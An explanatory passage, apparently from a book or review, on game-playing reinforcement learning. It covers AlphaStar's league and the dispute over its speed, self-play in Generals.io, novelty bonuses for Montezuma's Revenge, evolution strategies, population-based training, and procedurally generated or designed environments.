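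StarCraft II strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Fictitious self-play*, which trains an agent equally against all past versions, avoids the cycling but wastes most games on opponents the agent already beats. AlphaStar therefore chose opponent $B$ with probability proportional to $f(x)$, where $x$ is its chance of beating $B$, a method Vinyals and colleagues call *prioritised fictitious self-play*. The default rule, $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, favours the hardest opponents, and an alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents near the agent's own level. The table applies both rules to three past players, with $p = 2$.

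| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal sampling | Hardest first | Near own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The league consisted of twelve learning agents and frozen copies of them saved during training, which Vinyals and colleagues call players. The learning agents had three roles.

| Role | Agents | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation policy |
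|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them when it rarely wins | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
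| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | On beating every past player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents. If it finds a surprise attack that they can't stop, a frozen copy of it joins the league, and the main agents keep playing against it until they learn a defence. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. By the end, the league held almost 900 players. If opponents had been sampled equally, a trick that only one of them used would have come up about once in 900 games, so an agent could have ignored it.

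Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in a smaller setting, with one race, one map and shorter training. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised their rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure that compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 percent. This is good evidence that exploiters helped, although some of the test opponents came from full league training, which may have favoured agents trained in a similar way.

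Training against past opponents made much less difference to the rating. Plain self-play reached 1,519, only 21 points below the mixture of self-play and prioritised past opponents. But it forgot more, as its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture.

The full league of twelve agents trained for 44 days. Each agent used 32 of Google's TPU chips (384 in total) and ran 16,000 games at once.

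### The dispute over clicking

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar to the public in January 2019, presenting matches from the month before in which an early version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. Critics objected that the program had won battles through bursts of fast, exact clicking that no person could match, so the result was little evidence of strategic skill. Its average speed wasn't enough to test this objection, because a program can act slowly for most of a game and very fast during a few seconds of fighting.

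Given the match conditions, the critics had a strong case. That version of AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map without moving a camera, and it had looser limits on how often it could act. It could play only one race on one map, and TLO wasn't playing his usual race. A prototype that did use a camera then lost to MaNa, but they played only one game.

For the *Nature* evaluation, DeepMind tightened AlphaStar's limits after consulting professional players. The agent had to move a camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. Processing delayed each action by about 110 milliseconds, and the agent had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later. By the game's own count, it averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than human players (187 compared with 165 as Protoss), but its peaks were well below theirs.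 TLO, by then on the team and an author of the paper, said that it "feels very different from the initial show match in January" and considered the new conditions fair.

The new version also played all three races. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the exhibition version was preliminary, while the later one played the full game under conditions that professionals had approved, and its league started afresh from imitation-trained agents. The games took place on the official server, Battle.net. Opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know which games were against AlphaStar.

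AlphaStar's final agents won 61 of 90 games. They reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the European server. Their ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues used the same method to rate the professional player TLO from 200 recent games and got 6,334, so AlphaStar was not clearly better than a professional. Because the games were anonymous, they also didn't test how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

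This evaluation largely addresses the complaint about speed but doesn't fully address the one about precision, since the program could still select units anywhere on the map and never misclicked. In the smaller experiments, removing the limit on actions during training lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an unlimited agent refines its unit control at the expense of learning varied strategies. Once trained, though, an agent might still gain from extra speed in a fight.

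### Why cycles call for a population

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Wojciech Czarnecki of the AlphaStar team and colleagues, gives a more general argument for training against many opponents. It proposes that many games people play are *games of skill*, which combine a ladder, on which better players beat worse ones, with cycles between players on the same rung. There are few cycles among the best and worst players and many in the middle, so a plot with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width resembles a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in a broad class of games that includes Go, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and they found the predicted shape in all nine games they tested.

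Suppose StarCraft had three styles at each level of skill. An early attack beats a player who spends everything on the economy, a strong defence beats the early attack, and the economic player beats the defender by outgrowing them. An agent that trains only against its current self can keep switching between these styles without getting any better. If it has to beat all three, switching no longer helps, because each style loses to one of the others, so the agent has to reach a higher level of skill. Training against a population of opponents can therefore lead to real improvement, provided the population includes all three styles.

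Games between people show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycling among players with mid-range ratings.

These results show where cycles occur but don't prove that training will get stuck in them. Chess and Go belong to the same class, yet AlphaZero became superhuman at both while generating its training games with only the latest network.

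### Generals.io without a league

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides a more direct test with a much cheaper agent, trained without a league, human replays or a shaped reward. Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players expand their territory, which produces armies, and try to capture the enemy's base, or "general". They see only the cells next to their own, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Each player can make at most one move per half-second turn, which leaves little room for dispute over clicking speed.

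The agent is a transformer with 15 million weights, about a tenth of AlphaStar's size. It trained with PPO by playing only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four graphics cards, it played on the public ladder and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating of that period, by 32 to 18. The first result leaves little doubt that the agent is the stronger player, but the second is less certain because the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its win rate against shimatetsu is only 51 percent.

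The agent also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had used imitation, a shaped reward and a small population, and lost the other because of a connection failure. In a separate test, reward shaping sped up learning, giving a lead of 150 rating points after one day, but the lead shrank to 90 points after two days. Straka and colleagues suspect the lead would shrink further with more training.

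These results show that a league isn't always necessary for a real-time game with hidden information, which fits the findings on plain policy-gradient methods in Stratego and smaller games. They don't show that AlphaStar gained nothing from its league. Straka and colleagues didn't train a league on Generals.io for comparison, so one might still have produced a stronger or less exploitable agent. Their deployed agent also used a running average of the weights from roughly the last thousand iterations. The researchers suggest that this preserves skill against opponents the latest network no longer meets, which is one purpose of keeping past players in a league.

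Generals.io is also far simpler than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. Each order moves an army from one cell to a neighbouring one, so a full-sized board has at most 4,761 possible actions. Self-play games averaged about 730 turns. Its simulator can run over 40 million turns a second on one graphics card, whereas OpenAI needed tens of thousands of processor cores to play Dota 2 at half its normal speed. There is also less human competition, with several thousand active players and no professional scene like StarCraft's.

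Even here, the reward for winning was too rare to learn from at first. On a normal map the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained agent almost never captures its opponent's general by chance. Straka and colleagues began with the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the gap in five stages, advancing whenever the agent won 60 percent of its games against random play. This *distance curriculum* uses no human games, but it depends on knowing what makes the game easier. StarCraft II has no equally simple adjustment, because even with the bases closer together, an agent would still have to discover, for example, the long sequence of buildings that leads to an air force. Vinyals and colleagues used human replays because they thought random exploration would almost never find such sequences.

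## How do agents find rewards that are rare?

The Generals.io agent found its first rewards because the researchers could start the two generals close together. Most environments can't be adjusted this way. Researchers have mostly studied the problem of rare rewards on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple full of traps. DQN scored zero on it, and so did MuZero four years later.

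### The first key

The first reward is 100 points for a key in the opening room. To reach it, the character has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and from there to a platform on the right, climb down a second ladder, run left, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump up to the key. The character loses a life if it falls too far or touches the skull, and it earns no points before it reaches the key.

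The joystick allows 18 actions. If only one exact sequence of 20 actions led to the key, random play would produce it once in 18²⁰ attempts, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵. The real odds are far better, because many routes work and several actions often have the same effect. If any of 6 actions would do at each step, the chance would be one in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. Later rewards are harder to find, because they lie hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. Human players average 4,753 points.

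### Counting what the agent has seen

An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus for novelty that the algorithm adds to the game's own, *extrinsic* reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}.$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts. The agent trains on the sum, but researchers judge it by the game's score alone.

In a small environment the bonus can be $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$. It is 1 after one visit and 0.1 after a hundred. Counting visits fails in Atari, where the exact same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count stays at zero.

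Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. A density model estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be a screen's probability before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ its probability afterwards. With exact counts over $n$ screens, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving the two equations for $N$ gives

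$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4, the pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 1. If it rises only to 0.2574, the pseudo-count is about 25, because the model had little left to learn about that screen. The bonus, $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.01 at 25. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact screen has never appeared.

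With this bonus, a version of Double DQN learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the training DQN had received. Burda and colleagues list the average score as 3,700. The bonus also reduced the number of Atari games that A3C failed to learn from 15 to 10, out of 60.

### Rewarding surprise, and the noisy television

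Another approach rewards the agent for reaching situations it can't predict. The *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*, from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), turns each screen into a list of features, $\phi(s)$. A forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the intrinsic reward is its error:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

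where $\eta$ sets the scale. As the agent repeats an experience, the prediction improves and the bonus fades.

But suppose the environment contains a television that shows static. The next picture stays unpredictable however long the agent trains, so the prediction error never fades, and an agent that seeks out errors stays in front of the screen. This is the *noisy-TV problem*. To guard against it, the module learns its features by training a second model to predict, from the features of two successive screens, which action the agent took between them. Static doesn't help with this prediction, so the features tend to leave it out. This method fails when the agent's own actions have random results, as they would if it held a remote control that switched to random channels.

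Burda and colleagues found such a case in Montezuma's Revenge. They used *sticky actions*, which means the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never tell whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, while PPO with no bonus averaged 2,497. This agent predicted randomly chosen features instead of the learned features that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses. Learned features would probably have led to the same behavior, though, because the agent's actions affect which room it is in.

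Static is, in principle, less of a problem for pseudo-counts. They depend on how much the density model changes after training on a screen, so static should stop producing a bonus once the model has learned how often each pixel takes each colour.

### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced at OpenAI, changes the thing to be predicted. A network $f$ with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, trains on the screens the agent visits to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is its error:

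$$r^{i}(s) = \bigl\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

In random network distillation, a network with fixed random weights converts each screen into numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The agent is rewarded for the prediction error. The second network predicts well only for screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates a new screen. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so the agent earns no extra reward when it is unpredictable whether it will cross into the next room.

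The agent learns separate value functions for novelty and for points. The one for novelty includes rewards from after a game ends, because otherwise the agent would be too reluctant to risk a jump towards an unexplored room. The value function for points stops at the end of the game. If it didn't, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall |
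|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| PPO, prediction-error bonus | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO, RND bonus | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Even with no game reward, RND agents consistently found more than half. Once an agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a skull, perhaps because it had rarely experienced such dangerous moments. It also seldom finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has only four keys for six doors. Each opened door brings points, so the agent must give up two easy rewards to save keys for the end. The novelty bonus was too small to make that worthwhile.

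RND can still reward an agent for watching noise, because a source that keeps producing new pictures keeps producing prediction errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to an older remedy: rewarding the *improvement* in a model's predictions. Static earns no reward because predictions of it never improve. Burda and colleagues had thought such methods needed too much computation to run at scale. The 2025 version began to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

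### Never Give Up

Bonuses like RND's fade for good. Once a room is familiar, the agent has no reason to go back to it, even if an unexplored corridor leads out of it. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, added a second kind of novelty that starts afresh in every episode. The agent stores the features of each state it visits in a memory, which it empties when the episode ends. The bonus compares the current state $x_t$ with its nearest neighbours in the memory:

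$$r_t^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i} K\bigl(f(x_t), f_i\bigr)} + 0.001}.$$

The similarity $K$ is 1 for identical states and about 0.001 for states a typical distance apart. With ten neighbours, the bonus is 0.32 if all of them match the current state and 9.9 if all are at the typical distance. The algorithm then multiplies this by a factor $\alpha_t$, based on RND's error and limited to between 1 and 5:

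$$r_t^{i} = r_t^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\bigl\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\},\, 5\bigr\}.$$

A state the agent has never seen in training can earn up to five times the basic bonus, while a familiar state still earns the basic bonus in every episode.

The features come from the same action-guessing task that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module uses. Badia and colleagues tested them in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Their agent learned to follow each branch to its end and then turn back. For agents with RND or untrained features, stepping back and forth was enough to produce new pictures, so they learned only to avoid hitting the walls, which would have ended the episode.

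A bonus that never disappears would distort the agent's play, so one network learns 32 policies at once, with $\beta$ ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policy with $\beta = 0$ pursues only the game's points but shares its weights with the policies that also seek the bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, Never Give Up averaged 10,400 points. R2D2 with an RND bonus did equally well, so the new kind of novelty brought no gain there. On Pitfall, where the agent had to cross 14 rooms before its first reward, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points, while R2D2 with RND scored about zero. Training on each game took 35 billion frames, or about 18 years of play.

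### Agent57

Never Give Up played all 32 policies equally often, however useful they were. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses a *bandit* algorithm to choose between them. Such an algorithm, named after the slot machine, repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and gradually favours the better ones. Here each option is a policy with its own $\beta$ and discount, and the payoff is the game score for the episode. The best option changes as the agent learns, so during training the bandit uses only the last 160 episodes. It also picks at random half the time.

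The discounts run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which corresponds to looking ahead about 100 to 10,000 steps. Agent57 needed the longest of these for Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and every missed gate adds five seconds to the time. R2D2 could also beat the human score on Skiing with a discount of 0.9999, but using that discount in every game made training very unstable. The bandit can choose it for Skiing alone. Agent57 also estimates the two kinds of reward with separate networks,

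$$Q(s,a) = Q^{e}(s,a) + \beta\,Q^{i}(s,a),$$

because a single network struggled to represent both when their sizes differed greatly.

Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. It passed the baseline on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play, to pass it on Skiing. MuZero had higher mean and median scores but did worse on its weakest games. Its score at the fifth percentile of games was close to zero, while Agent57's was 117 percent of the human level.

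Agent57's successor, MEME, needed about 200 times less play to pass the human baseline on every game, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). It did not match all of Agent57's final scores. In Alien, for example, MEME averaged 83,683 points after a billion frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 at that stage, but Agent57 reached 252,890 after 90 billion.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

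An agent driven by a bonus has to relearn the way to a distant room each time its policy changes, and any random exploratory step along the way may kill it. *Go-Explore* (2019) separates returning to a place from exploring onward. It groups similar screens into *cells* and keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, each with a saved state of the emulator. It picks a promising cell, restores the saved state, and takes random actions from there. It adds new cells to the archive and replaces the route to an old cell when it finds a better one. This first phase produces only a recorded sequence of actions, which works because the game is deterministic during the search. In the second phase, a network learns to reproduce the result reliably when the game includes randomness.

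Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous record. It averaged over 650,000 when its cells, the groups of game states it treats as the same, were based on human knowledge of the game. Its score therefore depends heavily on which differences between screens the designer counts as important.

Critics objected that the comparison was unfair, because earlier agents had to walk back to distant rooms, and that the method was impractical, because a robot can't return to a saved moment. The researchers replied that many robots already train in simulators, which can restore states, and that the finished policy no longer needs to restore them. *First return, then explore* (2020) also presents a policy-based version, which trains a network to travel to a chosen cell and then explores from there. This version restores no states and can cope with randomness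 throughout, but it also has to learn how to reach the cell. That answers the objection for games, but a physical robot would still have to start over many times and survive its own exploration.

### Searching without a policy

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) also restores saved states but drops the archive of cells. Its method, *GowU*, runs groups of game copies in parallel. Each copy mostly repeats one random action for a short stretch. A copy that loses a life restarts from the surviving copy with the most points, and ties go to the copy whose screen is least familiar, as measured by RND's error. If every copy in a group loses a life, they all go back to earlier saved states.

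The search produces a route but no policy, so a second phase trains one with PPO. The agent starts near the end of a recorded route, and as it masters each stretch, its starting point moves further back. Earlier researchers had used this method with a human player's route. The table gives average scores.

| Game | GowU, search | GowU, final policy | Go-Explore | MEME | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
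| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 9,429 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | 7,821 | −3 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 2,583 | 1,859 |

GowU searched with sticky actions switched on, whereas Go-Explore searched in a deterministic game. The comparison still favours GowU in some ways, because MEME and RND can't restore states and the Go-Explore scores are for the version without human knowledge. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed GowU's novelty measure, the search failed. The search used only 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge, but training the final policy took far more.

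The method also solved simulated robot-hand tasks from camera images, including opening a door and driving a nail, with success rates of 95 to 100 percent. During the search, the hand received an extra reward for first touching the right object.

### Hints from language models

People who play Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already know that keys open doors. Researchers have begun to get this kind of knowledge from language models. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a language model reads a text map of a small grid world and suggests what to do. The suggestion becomes part of the agent's observation, so the agent can learn to ignore bad advice. About 76 percent of the suggestions reflected a correct reading of the map.

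On a task that required walking to an object, agents with hints reached a 50 percent success rate after 120,000 frames, while agents without hints needed 1.08 million. On a harder task, which required finding and picking up an object, agents with hints still failed most of the time. They finished with a success rate of 29.5 percent, while agents without hints never reached 25 percent.

*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to help divide a task in Montezuma's Revenge into subtasks. The designers describe the situation only by whether the character is at each of four landmarks and whether it has the key. The experiment covers only the first room, where the key and a door are worth 400 points in total. It therefore doesn't test whether a language model could help an agent save its keys for the end of the level,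 which RND failed to do.

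## Can populations and generated environments keep an agent learning?

Novelty bonuses help an agent find rewards in a fixed environment, but an agent that has mastered its environment has little more to learn there. Borrowing from biological evolution, researchers have tried to keep agents learning by training populations of them and by having a program generate new environments as the agents improve.

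### Evolution strategies

An *evolution strategy* makes random changes to a policy's weights, plays an episode with each changed version, and moves the weights towards the changes that brought high returns. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this old method could train deep networks. If $F$ is the return of an episode, $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ are random perturbations and $\sigma$ sets their size, the update is

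$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

Suppose a policy has a single weight of 2, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and the two perturbations are +1 and −1. The policy scores 12 points with a weight of 2.1 and 10 with a weight of 1.9. The sum is 12 − 10 = 2, and dividing by 2 × 0.1 gives 10, an estimate of how steeply the return rises with the weight. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.1.

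An evolution strategy needs no critic or discount, and it doesn't matter when in the episode the reward arrives. In a policy gradient, every random action adds noise, so the noise grows with episode length. An evolution strategy adds noise only to the weights, which gives it an advantage in long episodes when no good value estimates are available.

The main attraction of evolution strategies was speed. The workers share their random seeds beforehand, so each can reconstruct every other worker's perturbations and only has to send one number, its return. A worker in A3C sends a gradient with an entry for every weight. With evolution strategies, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on 18 cores.

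On most Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much play as A3C to match its final performance. Each frame took less computation, however, because the method doesn't calculate gradients through the network. With about equal computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

### What random networks revealed about Atari

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of 1,000 networks, each with over four million weights. In every generation, each network plays a game, and the best scorers become parents. The next generation consists of copies of the parents with small random changes, plus the best network unchanged.

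On 13 Atari games, this simple algorithm beat DQN, A3C and the evolution strategy on six games each. Such and colleagues then tried random search, which repeatedly draws random weights and keeps the best network. It beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then enter it. A network found by random search scored a median of 3,170 points over 200 test games, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

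Such and colleagues concluded that some Atari games may be easier than the low scores of leading algorithms had suggested. The Frostbite result supports this, because the network also played well from starting positions that the search had not used. The comparison is weaker evidence about the algorithms themselves, because it used the original DQN, which was trained on a fifth as many frames as the genetic algorithm, and because nine of the 13 games were ones where evolution strategies had done especially well or badly. On the simulated humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and performed slightly worse.

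A variant called *novelty search* ignores the reward and selects networks that behave differently from earlier ones. Such and colleagues tested it in a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end. Novelty search reached the goal, while DQN, a version of A3C, the evolution strategy and the ordinary genetic algorithm all got stuck.

### Copying the better learners

*Population-based training*, which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), combines selection with gradient learning. Each member of a population trains its own network with its own hyperparameters. At intervals, a member that has fallen behind copies the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, then varies the hyperparameters at random. For example, a member with a learning rate of 0.001 might copy a better member that uses 0.0005, change the rate to 0.0006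 and continue training. The search takes about as long as a single training run, though it uses many times the hardware. IMPALA's best agent on the 30 DMLab tasks was trained with this method.

The selection is greedy, which can hurt the final result. Lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score immediately, so members that lower it early spread through the population. Good hand-tuned schedules keep the rate high for much longer, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that they produce better networks in the end.

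### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, applied the method to a team game in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and tagging an opponent sends them back to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and every training game used a newly generated map.

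Each player makes 4,500 decisions in a game, and agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. The game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag, but these points don't necessarily reflect how much each event contributes to winning. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave every agent its own table $\mathbf{w}$, which assigns a reward to each of 13 events. Learning then took place at two levels. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy $\pi$ to maximise the rewards in the table,

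$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi \mid \mathbf{w}) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(\rho_t)\Bigr],$$

where $\rho_t$ stands for the points event at step $t$. Population-based training adjusted the table and the hyperparameters $\phi$ to maximise the chance of winning with the resulting policy:

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}, \phi) = \Pr\bigl(\text{the agent's team wins} \mid \mathbf{w}, \phi\bigr).$$

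Thirty agents trained together, mostly with teammates and opponents of similar skill. Weaker agents copied stronger ones, and each copied value had a 5 percent chance of changing by 20 percent. Early in training, the tables gave a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled.

The researchers held a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, on maps that neither side had seen. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. The agents reacted faster and hit with 80 percent of their tags, compared with 48 percent for humans. They still won more often than humans when the researchers cut their accuracy to a similar level.

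Two professional game testers then looked for weaknesses in a pair of agents that had stopped learning and so couldn't adapt to a repeated plan. On a single complex map, the testers won consistently after six hours of practice by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of games even after 12 hours of practice. AlphaStar's league later addressed this kind of weakness during training by including agents whose only role was to find it.

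### How many levels does an agent need?

An agent that always plays the same level can memorise when to jump without learning to recognise a gap. To measure this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built *Procgen*, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They trained PPO agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, then tested them on new levels.

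Agents trained on few levels scored far better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. The test score rose with the number of training levels, but some games needed as many as 10,000 to close the gap. In many games the training score also rose once the set was large enough, which is surprising because larger training sets are usually harder to fit in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

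They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, starting again from the first level after every failure, much as Atari agents do. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order became random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. High Atari scores may therefore depend more on memorisation than they appear to. Larger networks coped better with new levels, while a network like DQN's barely learned at all.

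Procgen tests agents on new levels of a familiar game, which is a modest kind of generalisation. Even then, training on thousands of levels doesn't ensure that an agent learns the intended goal if the levels all share an accidental feature, such as a coin that is always at the right-hand end.

### Designing levels for the learner

Another weakness of random generation is that most levels are too easy or too hard for a given agent. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm that creates problems while learning to solve them. POET keeps a growing collection of two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker trained by an evolution strategy. It makes new courses by altering existing ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers on one another's courses,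 because practice on one course may be the best preparation for another.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that POET wastes computation by testing every walker on many new courses and judging them by a threshold chosen by hand. Their own method, *PAIRED*, trains a network to design the levels. A designer rewarded only for making the learner fail would build impossible levels, so PAIRED adds a second agent, the *antagonist*, and rewards the designer for the *regret*:

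$$\text{Regret} = U(\pi^A) - U(\pi^P).$$

Here $U(\pi^A)$ is the antagonist's return on the level and $U(\pi^P)$ is the return of the learner, or *protagonist*. The antagonist trains to increase the regret and the protagonist to reduce it. Suppose reaching the goal quickly earns nearly 1 point and failing earns 0.

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
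| One wall to walk around | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer gets the most reward from the single wall. Once the protagonist can walk around it, the regret on that level falls to zero and the long maze becomes the better choice. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist respond to the protagonist as well as they jointly can, though training isn't guaranteed to reach one.

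A person designed the test mazes, and the agents had never seen them. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for agents trained on levels designed only to make them fail and 0 percent for agents trained on random levels. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of attempts and the others never did. Each percentage comes from only 50 attempts, but the gap on the harder mazes is large.

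Dharna and colleagues describe a case where the regret objective backfired. Dennis and colleagues had tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with the designer changing the resistance of the joints while the robot moved. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two agents. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in their scores without teaching the protagonist anything. The researchers never fully established how it did this, but the agents may have moved differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which agent was in control. In the maze experiments, the designer could not treat the agents differently in this way, because it had to finish the level before either agent entered it and both then played the same level.

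Two later methods do without a trained designer. *Prioritised level replay* generates levels at random and returns most often to those where the agent's value estimates have large errors, on the assumption that it has most to learn there. This assumption can fail as a curiosity bonus can, because a level with random rewards keeps producing errors. *ACCEL* (2022) adds mutation by making small edits to levels with high estimated regret and keeping the edited versions whose estimated regret is also high. Over many edits, an empty room can become a maze.

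### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's *XLand* varies the goal as well as the level. Its tasks take place in generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and sometimes other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding one object while keeping another out of an opponent's sight. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the training process selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent, and population-based training adjusted how it selected them. The trained agents could make progress on hand-written games they had not trained on, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

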